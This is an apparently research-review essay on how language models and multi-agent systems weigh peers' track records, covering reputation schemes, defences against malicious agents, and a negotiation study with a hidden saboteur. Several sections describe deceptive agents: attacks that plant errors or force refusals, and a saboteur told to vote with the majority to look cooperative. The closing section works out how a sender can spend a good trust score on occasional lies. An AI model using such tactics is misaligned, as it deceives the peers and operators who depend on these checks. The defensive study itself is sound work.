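Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, came closer to the ground squirrel experiment by pairing a reliable peer, which had answered all five earlier questions correctly, with an unreliable one, which had got all five wrong. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, by rewarding correct answers. They then had the reliable peer give a wrong answer and the unreliable peer give the right one.

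Both models largely ignored the record and judged the answers in front of them. A model that relied on the record should have failed badly after the swap, but Qwen's accuracy on mathematics questions fell only from 73.0% to 62.2%, and Llama's rose from 43.2% to 51.4%. When the peers also explained their reasoning, the swap changed scores by no more than about five points. Judging by the percentages, the mathematics test probably had only 37 questions, so small differences mean little, but neither model's accuracy fell sharply enough to suggest that it relied on the record.

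Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to split the task into two steps. The model first receives only the history and summarizes how reliable each peer has been. It then receives that summary, the new question and the peers' answers, but not the history. Without any training, this raised Qwen 2.5-3B's score on programming questions from 50.0% to 75.7%.

Larger models were then tested with four peers, one always right and three always wrong. The table shows the models' accuracy on 90 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, when the peers gave answers without explanations.

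| Model | Alone | With peers and a summary of their records | The same, after the reliable peer turns wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 96.7% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 85.6% | 81.1% |

DeepSeek and Gemini clearly used the peers' track records, and they did worse when the peer they trusted failed. GPT-5-mini gained less from that peer when it was right and lost less when it was wrong.

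The losses do not show that Gemini trusted the peer too much. A peer with five correct answers out of five scores 6/7, or about 0.86, by Jøsang and Ismail's formula, which is about the same as Gemini's own accuracy. So when the two disagree, a receiver with no other information has no reason to prefer either answer. But Zhou and colleagues warn that a reliable peer may later fail or fall under someone else's control.

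The paper's example history does not mark which answers were right, so a model has to work this out from its own knowledge. This is easy only when the earlier questions are easy, so the model is least able to identify a reliable peer on difficult questions, where it most needs help. Qwen 3-4B named the reliable peer 96.7% of the time on MMLU-Pro but 52.5% of the time on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where guessing would give 25%. DeepSeek, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash still named the reliable peer at least 85% of the time.

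A short history was often enough. In tests where the peers explained their answers, DeepSeek scored 83.3% with no history, 88.9% with two rounds and 96.7% with eight. Hare and Atkins's squirrels heard ten false alarms, but they had no written list to consult, as the models did. The peers' records were also as different as they could be, which makes the task much easier than distinguishing a caller that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 60%.

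Zhou and colleagues compared the larger models with versions that saw no history, so it is unclear whether these models need the two steps or would have used the history just as well in a single prompt.

### Reading a record without using it

A model may ignore a source's track record because it cannot tell which source is better, or because it can tell but answers as if it couldn't. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes *Learn2Discern*, a test with real news outlets that also separates these two errors.

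Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether 13 language models, several of them released in 2026, consider a source's record when deciding which report to accept. In each scenario, two sources contradict each other. One has been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked the model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which report it accepted. They then swapped the two records and left everything else unchanged.

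If the two reports are otherwise equally good, Bayes' rule gives odds of 7 to 1 in favour of the more reliable source. A model that always accepts the likelier report would change its answer every time the sources' track records were swapped, so the rate at which it accepts a given report would shift by 100 percentage points.

| Model | Names the source with the better record | Shift when the records change places |
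|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

Almost all of these answers about the record were correct, but the models differed in how much they used it. The record fully determined GPT-6 Sol's choices and had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B's. The earlier Qwen3.6-27B shifted by 4.0 points, so newer models do not always use the record more. GPT-5.4 responded strongly to when an event had happened and to whether reports came from independent observations, but hardly at all to who had been right before.

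The wording of the prompt can change the size of this shift. When Zhang and colleagues restated the facts about each source in plain prose, the shift rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 in Qwen3.6-27B. Laying the facts out as a ledger added little, but a ledger with a rule for weighing evidence brought both models to about 65 points. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B stayed below one point throughout. Zhou and colleagues' summaries may work for the same reason, since they also restate the record just before the model decides.

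Small models may follow a source even when told that it is useless. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave models four-option questions with a suggested answer and stated how often its source was right. A source that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its suggestion should have no effect. Below 25%, the suggestion should make a model less likely to choose that answer. Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B moved towards the suggested answer in both cases.

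By Bayes' rule, raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by 361, but it multiplied them by about 4.3 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. Even a suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the odds by about 50%. Both models moved away from an answer when a professor said it was wrong, so they can respond better to a plain denial than to a bad record.

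Training may be one cause. When Guo and colleagues rewarded a small artificial model for following hints, it began to follow even a source that carried no information. They have not shown that this happened to Qwen or Gemma, and larger models may behave differently.

### Majorities and persuasive arguments

Zhou and colleagues also tested what happens when both peers are wrong. Qwen 2.5-3B scored 64.9% on the mathematics questions after training without peers, but only 5.4% after training with peers when both gave wrong answers. To answer correctly in that case, the model had to reject the reliable peer as well as the unreliable one and solve the problem itself.

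Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, studied majorities with no track record. They showed 12 open-weight models seven peers that all gave the same wrong answer. The models switched to the peers' answer in 13.3% of trials. This rose to 16.4% when the researchers assigned the model to "Group Blue" and labelled the peers blue as well, and fell to 4.2% when they labelled the peers green.

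Siberian jays also judge callers by group membership, but the peers' colour labels were unrelated to their interests or accuracy. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the rate at which they yielded to an unlabelled majority to 6.7% and removed most of the labels' effect.

A single peer with the right answer did not clearly reduce the models' conformity. In Solomon Asch's experiments, one such ally cut people's conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Across all the kinds of group that Soffer and colleagues tested, an ally from the majority's own group made no clear difference. An ally from the other group made models yield to their own group more often, 21.4% of the time instead of 16.7%. A truthful warning from an outsider can therefore make a model more likely to go along with its own group's mistake.

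Peers' arguments can do more harm than their answers alone. On 40 GPQA questions, GPT-5-mini scored 82.5% by itself and 87.5% when it saw the answers of one honest and three deceptive peers. When it also saw their reasoning, it scored 75.0%. Adding a summary of the peers' records raised the score to 85.0%, so the records helped against misleading arguments, though the gain was only four questions. Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.5% with or without the arguments. The experiment does not isolate the effect of a confident tone, because the honest peer in the printed example sounds as certain as the deceptive ones.

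Some models give agreement more weight when the sources made separate observations. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adding a second speaker who passed on the same observation changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 5.7 points. Replacing the shared observation with a separate one changed them by 58.7 points. The same replacement changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.3. GPT-5.4's choices thus depend on where reports come from, even though they depend little on the sources' past accuracy.

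### One mistake by a good source

None of these experiments directly tests whether a model stops trusting a reliable source too soon. By Jøsang and Ismail's formula, a source with seven correct reports scores about 0.89, and one mistake lowers this only to 0.80. A receiver that stopped listening at that point would ignore reports that are still likely to be correct.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, one source had been wrong in one of eight reports and the other in half of its reports. GPT-6 Sol followed the more accurate source every time, so one error does not make it treat a good source like a poor one. But it could have preferred that source without trusting either very much.

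In Zhou and colleagues' swap, a peer with a perfect record makes its first mistake, and the test ends there. An experimenter could learn more by telling the model that the peer was wrong, asking a new question and measuring how much weight the model still gives the peer's answer. Moving the mistake from the beginning to the end of the peer's history would show whether the model gives more weight to recent errors, as the magpies that lost interest within four minutes seemed to.

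The weight a model gives a peer's report can be measured. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which a model guesses which of two urns a coloured chip came from, with help from a reporter that tells the truth 80% of the time, a figure the model does not know. If the urns are perfectly distinct, such a report should multiply the odds by 4. A model that treats the reporter as right half the time effectively ignores it and leaves the odds unchanged. Adding a single known mistake to this game would show whether the model gives the reporter slightly less weight or ignores it altogether.

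### A record in the prompt and a record from experience

An animal learns how reliable a caller is from events that affect it, such as running from a false alarm and losing feeding time. The models received a peer's record ready-made and lost nothing by misreading it. The experiments on models therefore test whether a receiver can use a record, while the animal experiments also test whether it can build one. Agents that bargain repeatedly are in a situation closer to the animals', because misplaced trust can reduce their earnings.

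When Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward small models for correct answers, the models mostly learned to judge the answers in front of them. They started using their peers' history well only when the researchers separated it from the new question and also rewarded them for naming the reliable peer. With both changes, Qwen 2.5-3B scored 100% on the mathematics and programming tests in which peers explained their reasoning. With the added reward but no separation, its mathematics score when peers gave answers without explanations fell from 73.0% to 62.2%, because it found shortcuts in the current answers.

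A language model also retains nothing from a conversation once it ends, unless the agent built on it stores something. Without such storage, the model can't recognize a peer that misled it the day before, even if the peer keeps the same name. Ordinary agent memory only partly solves this problem because, as Feng and colleagues point out, it records what peers said but not which of them were right. Their system keeps the reliability record outside the model.

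## Combining the reports of AI agents by their track records

Language models often fail to use a peer's track record even when they read it correctly, so some designers have a separate program weigh the agents' answers. The program scores each agent, sets a weight for its answer and combines the answers, but it still needs a way to determine which answers were right.

Designers of multi-agent systems kept track records of agents long before language models existed. REGRET (2001), by Jordi Sabater and Carles Sierra, took account of an agent's social ties and context, so a seller could have a good reputation for quality but a bad one for late delivery. FIRE (2004) combined several kinds of evidence, including an agent's role and references from its earlier partners. TRAVOS (2006) used past interactions to estimate how likely an agent was to do what it had agreed to do. Feng and colleagues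 point out that these models mostly sorted interactions into predefined categories.

In trade, both sides can usually see whether the goods arrived. Hare and Atkins's squirrels likewise saw a badger with one caller's alarms and none with the other's. An agent that asks others to solve a hard problem often can't tell whether their answers are right. To judge the answers, four recent schemes use the correct answer, a language model's judgement, or, in part, agreement among the agents.

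### Records checked against the right answer

Feng and colleagues' system, Σ-Mem, learns the correct answer after every decision. It represents each question by a vector, a list of numbers that stands for the skills the question calls for. For each agent it stores a table of numbers, M, which starts at zero. After the agent answers a question with vector φ, the system updates the table:

new M = γ × old M + η × c × φφᵀ

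Here c is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, η sets how much one answer counts, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of older answers. The agent's score on a new question with vector ψ is ψᵀMψ. Each past answer therefore raises the score if it was right and lowers it if it was wrong, in proportion to the square of the similarity between the past question and the new one. A success on a question with a similarity of 0.5 counts a quarter as much as one on an identical question. Vervets also carried distrust from one call to a related one, but in Σ-Mem the amount carried over varies with the similarity.

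The system can send a question to the agent with the highest score before any agent has answered, or it can add up the scores of the agents that gave each answer and choose the answer with the highest total. It can also use the record to shift a central model's internal calculations while that model judges the answers. A second record shows which agents tend to be right or wrong together.

Feng and colleagues tested Σ-Mem with three small models, one good at mathematics, one at answering from documents and one at programming. They changed which agent was reliable, so that 0%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the evidence contradicted the original pattern. None of the agents was malicious. The table shows the results with Qwen3.5-9B as the central model.

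| Evidence against the original pattern | Central model alone | With Σ-Mem |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5% | 71.8% |
| 50% | 68.9% | 66.0% |
| 70% | 69.7% | 71.4% |
| 90% | 71.0% | 77.0% |

The smallest central model, Qwen3-0.6B, gained the most from Σ-Mem. On its own, it chose the same agent for about two-thirds of the questions, no matter how unreliable that agent had become. In the 90% test, Σ-Mem raised its accuracy from 46.2% to 71.1%.

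When the evidence was evenly mixed, most of the central models performed worse with the record than without it. Feng and colleagues reply that the system faithfully stored an ambiguous history. But a receiver should rely less on an ambiguous record and more on the current answers. Feng and colleagues leave that adjustment for future work.

On six benchmarks outside its training, voting weighted by the agents' track records scored about 61%, compared with 59.1% for a simple majority and 57.5% for the best single agent. Picking the best agent for each benchmark with hindsight would have scored 60.8%, so the track records seem mainly to reflect which agent was best at which benchmark. Weighted voting beat a simple majority by less than two percentage points, even though the system received the correct answer after every question. Its accuracy fell when the researchers withheld some of those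 answers.

### Judging the message as well as the sender

When nobody can supply the right answer, a receiver can look for signs of unreliability in the message itself. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) does this with six criteria based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, freedom from bias, clarity and quality of language.

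Their method measures attention, the weights that determine how strongly each part of a text affects a language model's processing. They assembled more than 20,000 messages, each with one fault or none. Faulty messages received more attention in a small Llama model, in patterns that depended on the fault. They trained six simple statistical classifiers, one for each criterion, to recognise these patterns. The system blocks a message if any of the six scores passes its threshold.

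It also keeps a record for each agent, and removes any agent whose messages it has flagged more than 80% of the time over the last 20 questions.

The main tests gave small groups of agents, each with one compromised member, tasks in physics, mathematics, programming and general reasoning. The system caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages, and wrongly flagged 7% to 10% of messages when there was no attack. A language model asked to rate the messages caught at most 68% of the malicious ones. With three of four agents compromised, the attention method still caught at least 75%.

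One attack was designed to make the group refuse its task. On physics questions, in a group where every agent could message every other, it succeeded 94.6% of the time without a defence. Blocking messages cut this to 23.5%, and removing agents as well cut it to 1.4%. Attacks that planted errors were harder to stop. In the same group, one raised the error rate from 39.6% to 74.5%, and blocking brought it down only to 49.1%. When there was no attack, blocking raised error rates by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points across the tests.

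The classifier for factual accuracy is the weakest. At its threshold, it catches 91% of false messages but also flags 33% of those that aren't false. In doubtful cases, the system therefore uses another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to check the facts with Google Search. Unlike an irrelevant or confused message, a well-written falsehood may have no obvious faults. Capuchins seem to have the same difficulty with one another's false alarms.

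The rule for removing agents works best against an agent that misleads all the time. Suppose the system flags 85% of bad messages and 8% of good ones. If half of an agent's messages are bad, the system will flag about 46% of all its messages, far short of the 80% needed for removal, and the agent will probably stay. Blocking flagged messages would still stop most of the bad ones. He and colleagues discuss agents that behave well at first and mislead later, but they did not test any.

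### Second-hand reports

A receiver can learn about a sender faster by asking others, but they may lie. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RAPS, a scheme that uses second-hand reports with some caution. It treats agents like wireless devices that join and leave a network, and builds on a reputation system that Buchegger and Le Boudec designed after CONFIDANT. Agents declare what kinds of message they can handle, and the system passes messages to suitable agents.

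Each agent has a watchdog, a language model that judges whether a peer's message is useful and correct. The agent keeps two counts for the peer, x for bad messages and y for good ones. Both start at 1, as in Jøsang and Ismail's formula. After each message the counts become

x = 0.9 × old x + s

y = 0.9 × old y + (1 − s)

where s is 1 if the watchdog objects and 0 if it does not. The peer's rating is x / (x + y), so a low rating is good. The agent sends messages only to peers with a rating below 0.7.

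Because old entries lose a tenth of their weight with each new message, the record never holds more than about ten messages' worth of evidence. If the agent uses only its own observations, a newcomer reaches the limit after two bad messages. A peer with a long, spotless record reaches it after 12, so it can still mislead the agent several times before then.

To use second-hand evidence, the agent asks witnesses for their counts. It compares each witness's rating of the peer with its own, taking into account how much evidence each rating is based on. A large difference lowers its trust in the witness. The agent accepts a report if it passes this comparison or comes from a witness the agent already trusts. It multiplies the witness's counts by a number below 1 before adding them to its own.

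Suppose an agent has x = 2 and y = 6 for a peer, which gives a rating of 0.25. A witness reports five bad messages and five good ones. The agent multiplies both numbers by 0.2, so it adds 1 to each of its counts, and the rating rises to 3/10. At full weight, the report would have raised it to 7/18, or about 0.39.

Five such witnesses would also raise the rating to 0.39, even at the reduced weight. The reduction therefore limits one witness's influence, but a group of liars could still outweigh the agent's own evidence if their reports were close enough to its rating to be accepted. The comparison may also lower the standing of the first witness to see a trusted peer turn bad, because its accurate warning will disagree with everyone else's reports.

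Li and colleagues tested RAPS with lying agents on 153 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table compares RAPS with a version without the reputation system and with ordinary debate between agents.

| Honest agents and liars | RAPS | RAPS without reputation | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 88.2% | 86.9% | 85.0% |
| 4 and 1 | 87.6% | 83.7% | 78.4% |
| 3 and 2 | 84.3% | 69.3% | 62.1% |
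| 2 and 3 | 83.0% | 33.3% | 30.7% |
| 5 and 5 | 86.3% | 53.6% | 47.7% |

RAPS remained accurate even when liars outnumbered honest agents, which a scheme based on majority opinion could hardly do, probably because of its watchdog. The watchdog runs on the same model as the agents, and that model answered 81.7% of the questions correctly by itself, so it could detect many lies without using any track record. The liars were also easy to learn about because they were instructed to lie all the time. On questions beyond the model's ability, the watchdog would be no better at finding the right answer than the agents it judges. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that liars can do damage before the ratings have formed.

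### Checking an answer before trusting the record

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies debates in which several agents answer the same question and a program combines their answers. The only visible outcome of such a debate is the combined answer, which does not show which agents deserve credit for it.

Their system therefore estimates the quality of every answer itself. Normally three-quarters of the estimate comes from a small language model trained to predict whether an answer is correct, and the rest from agreement with the other answers. The system starts from the weight an agent has earned with its past answers, then raises or lowers it according to the quality of the current answer and any signs of manipulation. An agent with a good record can thus lose its influence the first time it cheats.

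After each question, MiniRep updates a long-term average of the agent's quality and a separate score for its recent answers. The recent score moves 30% of the way towards a worse result but only 8% of the way towards a better one, so it falls faster than it recovers. A suspicious answer also cuts the agent's weight sharply for at least the next three tasks.

MiniRep limits the influence of agents built on the same model, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. The combined weight of m such agents cannot exceed the largest individual weight multiplied by

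1 + 0.15 × (√m − 1)

Three equally weighted copies of the same model together count as about 1.11 agents, and ten count as 1.32. A second ground squirrel's alarm may add more than a second copy's report, because it can come from a separate observation. This limit on the combined weight of copies works only if the system knows which agents share a model, and someone running Sybil identities would try to hide that.

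The tests used ten agents from seven language models, and three of the ten were malicious. Each agent answered 100 questions in mathematics, 100 in programming and 100 on the emotions expressed in short texts. In two of the seven kinds of attack, the malicious agents behaved well for 30 questions before they began to cheat. The table gives average accuracy for MiniRep, EigenTrust (an older reputation system for file-sharing networks), Jøsang and Ismail's formula, and a simple majority vote.

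| Method | Mathematics, no attack | Mathematics, attacked | Programming, no attack | Programming, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 59.25% | 43.75% | 79.50% | 51.75% |
| Jøsang and Ismail's formula | 55.25% | 54.37% | 76.75% | 73.87% |
| EigenTrust | 56.00% | 42.01% | 76.50% | 77.92% |
| MiniRep | 66.75% | 61.95% | 77.75% | 78.15% |

Simple majority voting did well in programming when nobody cheated, but lost almost 28 points under attack. MiniRep's clearest success was in mathematics, where it beat every other method in 84 of 112 attack conditions, although it already had a large lead there without an attack. The attacks reduced its accuracy by 4.8 points, compared with 0.9 for Jøsang and Ismail's older formula, which started from a lower accuracy. MiniRep's advantage probably comes largely from its check on the current answer, but the experiments do not separate the effects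 of its parts.

That check is only as reliable as the small model that does it. In mathematics, this model gave low marks to about 98% of the attackers' false answers, but also to about 45% of all other answers, some of which were honest mistakes. The older reputation systems learned from the same marks after each question, so the same errors affected their scores. When all ten agents ran on weaker models, MiniRep lost its lead in mathematics and scored 35.7%, against 36.0% for Jøsang and Ismail's formula.

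### Learning reliability from agreement alone

A program can estimate how reliable its sources are without ever learning a right answer or using a model as a judge. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) applies this idea to language models and credits the general method to the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who published it in 1979.

A simple case shows why it works. Three sources answer the same yes-or-no questions. They make their mistakes independently, and each is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no. Two sources with accuracies p and q agree when both are right or both are wrong:

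agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Call 2p − 1 a source's edge over guessing, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect source. The equation then becomes

2 × agreement − 1 = edge of one source × edge of the other

Suppose the first and second sources agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%. The products of their edges are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the last gives the square of the first source's edge:

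0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

Its edge is therefore 0.8 and its accuracy 0.9. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives edges of 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two sources, so their accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7. Two sources would not be enough to work out the accuracies, because a single rate of agreement fits many pairs of accuracies.

Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same agreement. To choose between the two solutions, we have to assume that the sources do better than chance. For panels of AI judges, *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses the solution that fits the majority's votes. We cannot tell from agreement alone that most of a group is systematically wrong.

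Dawid and Skene's method also covers sources that make one kind of error more than another, because it can estimate a caller's hit rate and false-alarm rate separately. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the two steps of the method. It first uses its current estimates of the error rates to calculate the probability of each possible answer to every question, then uses those probabilities to improve the estimates. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

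Once the program has the accuracies, Bayes' rule shows how to combine the reports. A yes from a source with accuracy p multiplies the odds of yes by p / (1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each source's vote should have the weight

log(p / (1 − p))

With natural logarithms, the weights are 2.20 for the first source, 1.39 for the second and 0.85 for the third. If the first answers yes and the other two answer no, no wins by 2.23 to 2.20. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the probability of no is only about 0.51. A source that nearly always lies, with an accuracy of 0.1, gets a weight of −2.20, so the program counts its yes as evidence for no, as strong as a no from the first source.

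Any two of the three sources in the example outweigh the other, so the weighted vote always gives the same result as a simple majority. The vote is right 90.2% of the time, hardly better than the first source alone. If the third source's accuracy were 0.69 instead of 0.7, the first would outweigh the other two together and decide every question. Weights therefore matter most when sources differ greatly in accuracy, and *A Jury, Not an Electorate* notes that equal weights often do about as well.

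The weights are optimal only if the sources make their mistakes independently. Suppose the third source repeats all the second's errors and adds some of its own, so that its accuracy is still 0.7. Both sources are then right on 70% of questions and both wrong on 20%. When both answer no, the odds of no rise by a factor of only 3.5, instead of about 9.3 for independent sources. The first source's yes raises the odds of yes by a factor of 9, so yes is more likely, with a probability of 0.72.

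Shared errors also distort the estimates of accuracy. If their errors were independent, the second and third sources would both be wrong on 6% of questions. If they were both wrong on 12%, they would agree 74% of the time instead of 62%, and the calculation would give accuracies of 0.78, 0.92 and 0.78 for the three sources. The best source would look no better than the worst, and readers could not detect the mistake from the figures.

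### How often models make the same mistakes

This happens with real language models. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026), a group of weak agents built on Llama 3.2 tended to err together on 160 MMLU questions. Dawid and Skene's method treated their agreement as a sign of accuracy and ranked them first. The correlation between its ranking and the true one was −0.62, where 1 means a perfect ranking and −1 a reversed one. A method that allows for dependence between agents reached 0.94. Its correlation was lower with more questions, at 0.75 for 5,000 and 0.68 for 10,000, and on two other tests it could not recover a ranking.

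Shared errors are common even among models from different companies. If two models guessed at random on a four-option question and both were wrong, they would choose the same wrong option a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often this happens among several hundred models from public leaderboards. Two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, the figure was 99.87%. MiniRep's limit on copies of a model would miss such a pair, because it relies on knowing which agents share a model.

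The same study found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. Voting may therefore improve accuracy less in a group of better models.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote could not identify which one.

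Statisticians have a rough formula for this loss. If n sources have errors with correlation r, their average is worth that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent sources. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a paper about panels of AI judges with the title *Nine judges, two effective votes*. By this formula, nine judges would be worth two if the correlation between their errors were about 0.44.

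A program can discount shared errors if it knows which agents tend to fail together. Σ-Mem stores this information in its second record, and adding that record raised accuracy in 18 of 20 comparisons, by up to three percentage points. But Σ-Mem learns these patterns from correct answers, and without any, a program cannot tell whether agents that all agree are right or wrong.

However, a small number of questions with known answers can be enough to rank sources by accuracy. If one source is right 90% of the time and another 70%, a test of 50 such questions will rank them correctly about 99% of the time. The operator of a group of agents could mix test questions in with the real ones, as long as the agents cannot tell them apart.

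## AI agents that negotiate repeatedly and keep trust scores

Most of the language models described so far were given their peers' records or relied on a separate program to keep them. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, studied agents that form their own judgments of their partners but lose out by using those judgments badly. The agents negotiate with the same partners 20 times, and one partner secretly wants every negotiation to fail.

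### Twenty negotiations with a hidden saboteur

Five agents play organisations that negotiate over a public project, such as permits for small freight depots in Chicago. They must settle five issues with four options each, so there are 1,024 possible deals. Each agent has private scores for the options, adding up to at most 100 for a whole deal, and a private threshold, which is its payoff if the negotiation fails.

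The agents take turns proposing a deal, and the others vote on it and explain their votes in public. A deal passes if four of the five accept it, counting the proposer. If no deal passes within 15 rounds, the negotiation fails.

The saboteur poses as an ordinary party, but its threshold is above 100, so no deal can satisfy it. Every game has at least seven deals that meet the thresholds of all four honest agents, who can pass any of them without the saboteur. Honest agents are either general agents, which accept any deal that meets their threshold and protects their main priorities, or hard bargainers, which hold out for more until they have good evidence that the others cannot concede more. One setting had two of each, and the other had one hard bargainer and three general agents. In each condition, the researchers ran the series of 20 games ten times.

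The experiments covered six versions of four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini, both with reasoning, reached a deal in about 95% of games without any trust scores, so scores could add little. The versions without reasoning often accepted deals that were worse for them than no deal. The main results therefore come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, two 2025 models that reached a deal in fewer than half of their games.

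Each agent kept a private trust score between 0 and 1 for each partner, starting at 0.5. The agents could not reread earlier games while negotiating, so these scores were all they carried over. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of updating them. In two, the language model read the transcript after each game, rated each partner from 0 to 1 and calculated

new trust = 0.7 × old trust + 0.3 × rating

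The model chose its own criteria in the free-form version. In the rubric version, it used five measures, including how often a partner voted against a deal that failed by one vote and how often the partner's votes contradicted its stated priorities.

In the third method, the model only counted each partner's good and bad acts. Keeping a commitment was a good act, and raising a new, unexplained objection after others had met the old one was a bad act. A program then applied Jøsang and Ismail's formula, using each game's counts as shares, so four good acts and one bad one added 0.8 to r and 0.2 to s. After one such game, the score was 1.8/3, or 0.6. The program multiplied the old totals by 0.9 before adding each new game's shares.

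### Why finding the saboteur did not produce agreement

By the fifth game with two hard bargainers, honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Over all 20 games, the free-form method was the most accurate method for Gemini (about 98%) but the least accurate for Grok (75% to 89%). The rubric was the most accurate for Grok and the least accurate for Gemini. The formula stayed above 89% with both models.

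The formula separated the partners mainly by raising the scores of honest ones, to between 0.75 and 0.80. The saboteur's score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, about the same as a stranger's. The rules did not count a rejection alone as a bad act, and a saboteur can do most of its damage by rejecting deals. With free-form scores, Grok's hard bargainers trusted the saboteur more than Grok's general agents did (0.56 against 0.31 in one condition), apparently because they took its steady rejections as a sign of reliability.

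Some agents saw only their scores and a short definition of trust. Others also received advice on how to use the scores, such as settling with partners they trusted instead of waiting for one that kept blocking deals. The table shows the share of games with one hard bargainer that ended in a deal.

| What the agents received | Grok | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% | 36.5% |
| Scores from the formula | 35.5% | 45.0% |
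| Scores from the formula, with advice | 68.5% | 46.0% |
| Free-form scores | 45.0% | 48.5% |
| Free-form scores, with advice | 68.5% | 52.5% |
| Random scores, with advice | 55.5% | 33.5% |

Without advice, no type of score clearly raised the number of deals for either model in either setting. With advice, Grok's share of deals rose by up to 23 percentage points. The share rose almost as much when Sarker and colleagues gave advised Grok agents the scores that unadvised agents had formed (25.0 points on average) as when advised agents formed their own (25.8 points), so better scores were not the reason for the gain.

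The advice may have helped even without useful scores. Grok did ten points better with random scores than with none, although that difference could be due to chance. The advice also included reasoning the agents would otherwise have had to do themselves, namely that one partner's vote might already be lost and that a proposer should then satisfy everyone else.

A deal survives one rejection, so once the saboteur rejects it, every honest agent has a veto. The agents often failed to work this out for themselves. With two hard bargainers, about 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores included an honest proposal that would have suited every honest agent, but that the saboteur and one hard bargainer rejected. For Grok the figure was up to 48%. The hard bargainer usually knew which partner to distrust, but in only 0.8% of cases did it recognise that its own vote was decisive. One agent reasoned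 that the deal would fail however it voted, because a distrusted partner would reject the deal.

A hard bargainer also can't decide whether to accept an offer from a trust score alone. The receiver in the alarm-call examples could compare a score directly with its action threshold, but a hard bargainer has to estimate its chance of getting a better deal. Suppose an offer is worth 77 to it, a failed negotiation is worth 67, and it hopes for 92, as one agent in the study did. Holding out is worthwhile only if the chance of getting 92 exceeds 10/25, or 40%. But the best deal that suited all the honest agents was worth only about 83 to a hard bargainer on average. If 83 is the most it can get, the chance of getting it has to exceed 10/16, or about 63%. Knowing that a proposer is honest helps only if the hard bargainer infers that the proposer has little more to give.

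Grok made this inference more often after the advice, and its hard bargainers accepted more honest offers. Gemini ignored or set aside its trust scores in 74% to 94% of the rejections that prevented a deal, so the advice changed little. GPT-5.4 similarly failed to use a source's record that it had read correctly. Such failures may matter less for models that bargain better, since two of the models tested reached agreement nearly every time without any trust scores.

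### How a sender can spend a good score

The saboteur was told in its instructions that its vote matters only when it is decisive, and that voting with the majority at other times would make it look cooperative. A sender can exploit a trust score in the same way, by being honest when it loses little by doing so.

Jøsang and Ismail's formula gives a sender with 20 honest reports and no lies a score of 21/22, or 0.95. One lie lowers the score only to 21/23, or 0.91. It takes 20 lies in total to lower it to 0.5, the score of a newcomer.

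Forgetting limits this credit. If old reports lose a tenth of their weight in each round, as in RAPS, a record never holds more than the equivalent of ten new reports. The score therefore stays below 11/12, or about 0.92, and falls towards 1/12 for a sender that always lies. Sarker and colleagues give these as strict bounds on their program's scores. A perfect partner would reach about 0.91 in their 20 games.

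After k lies in a row, a sender with a long perfect record has a score of

(10 × 0.9ᵏ + 1) / 12

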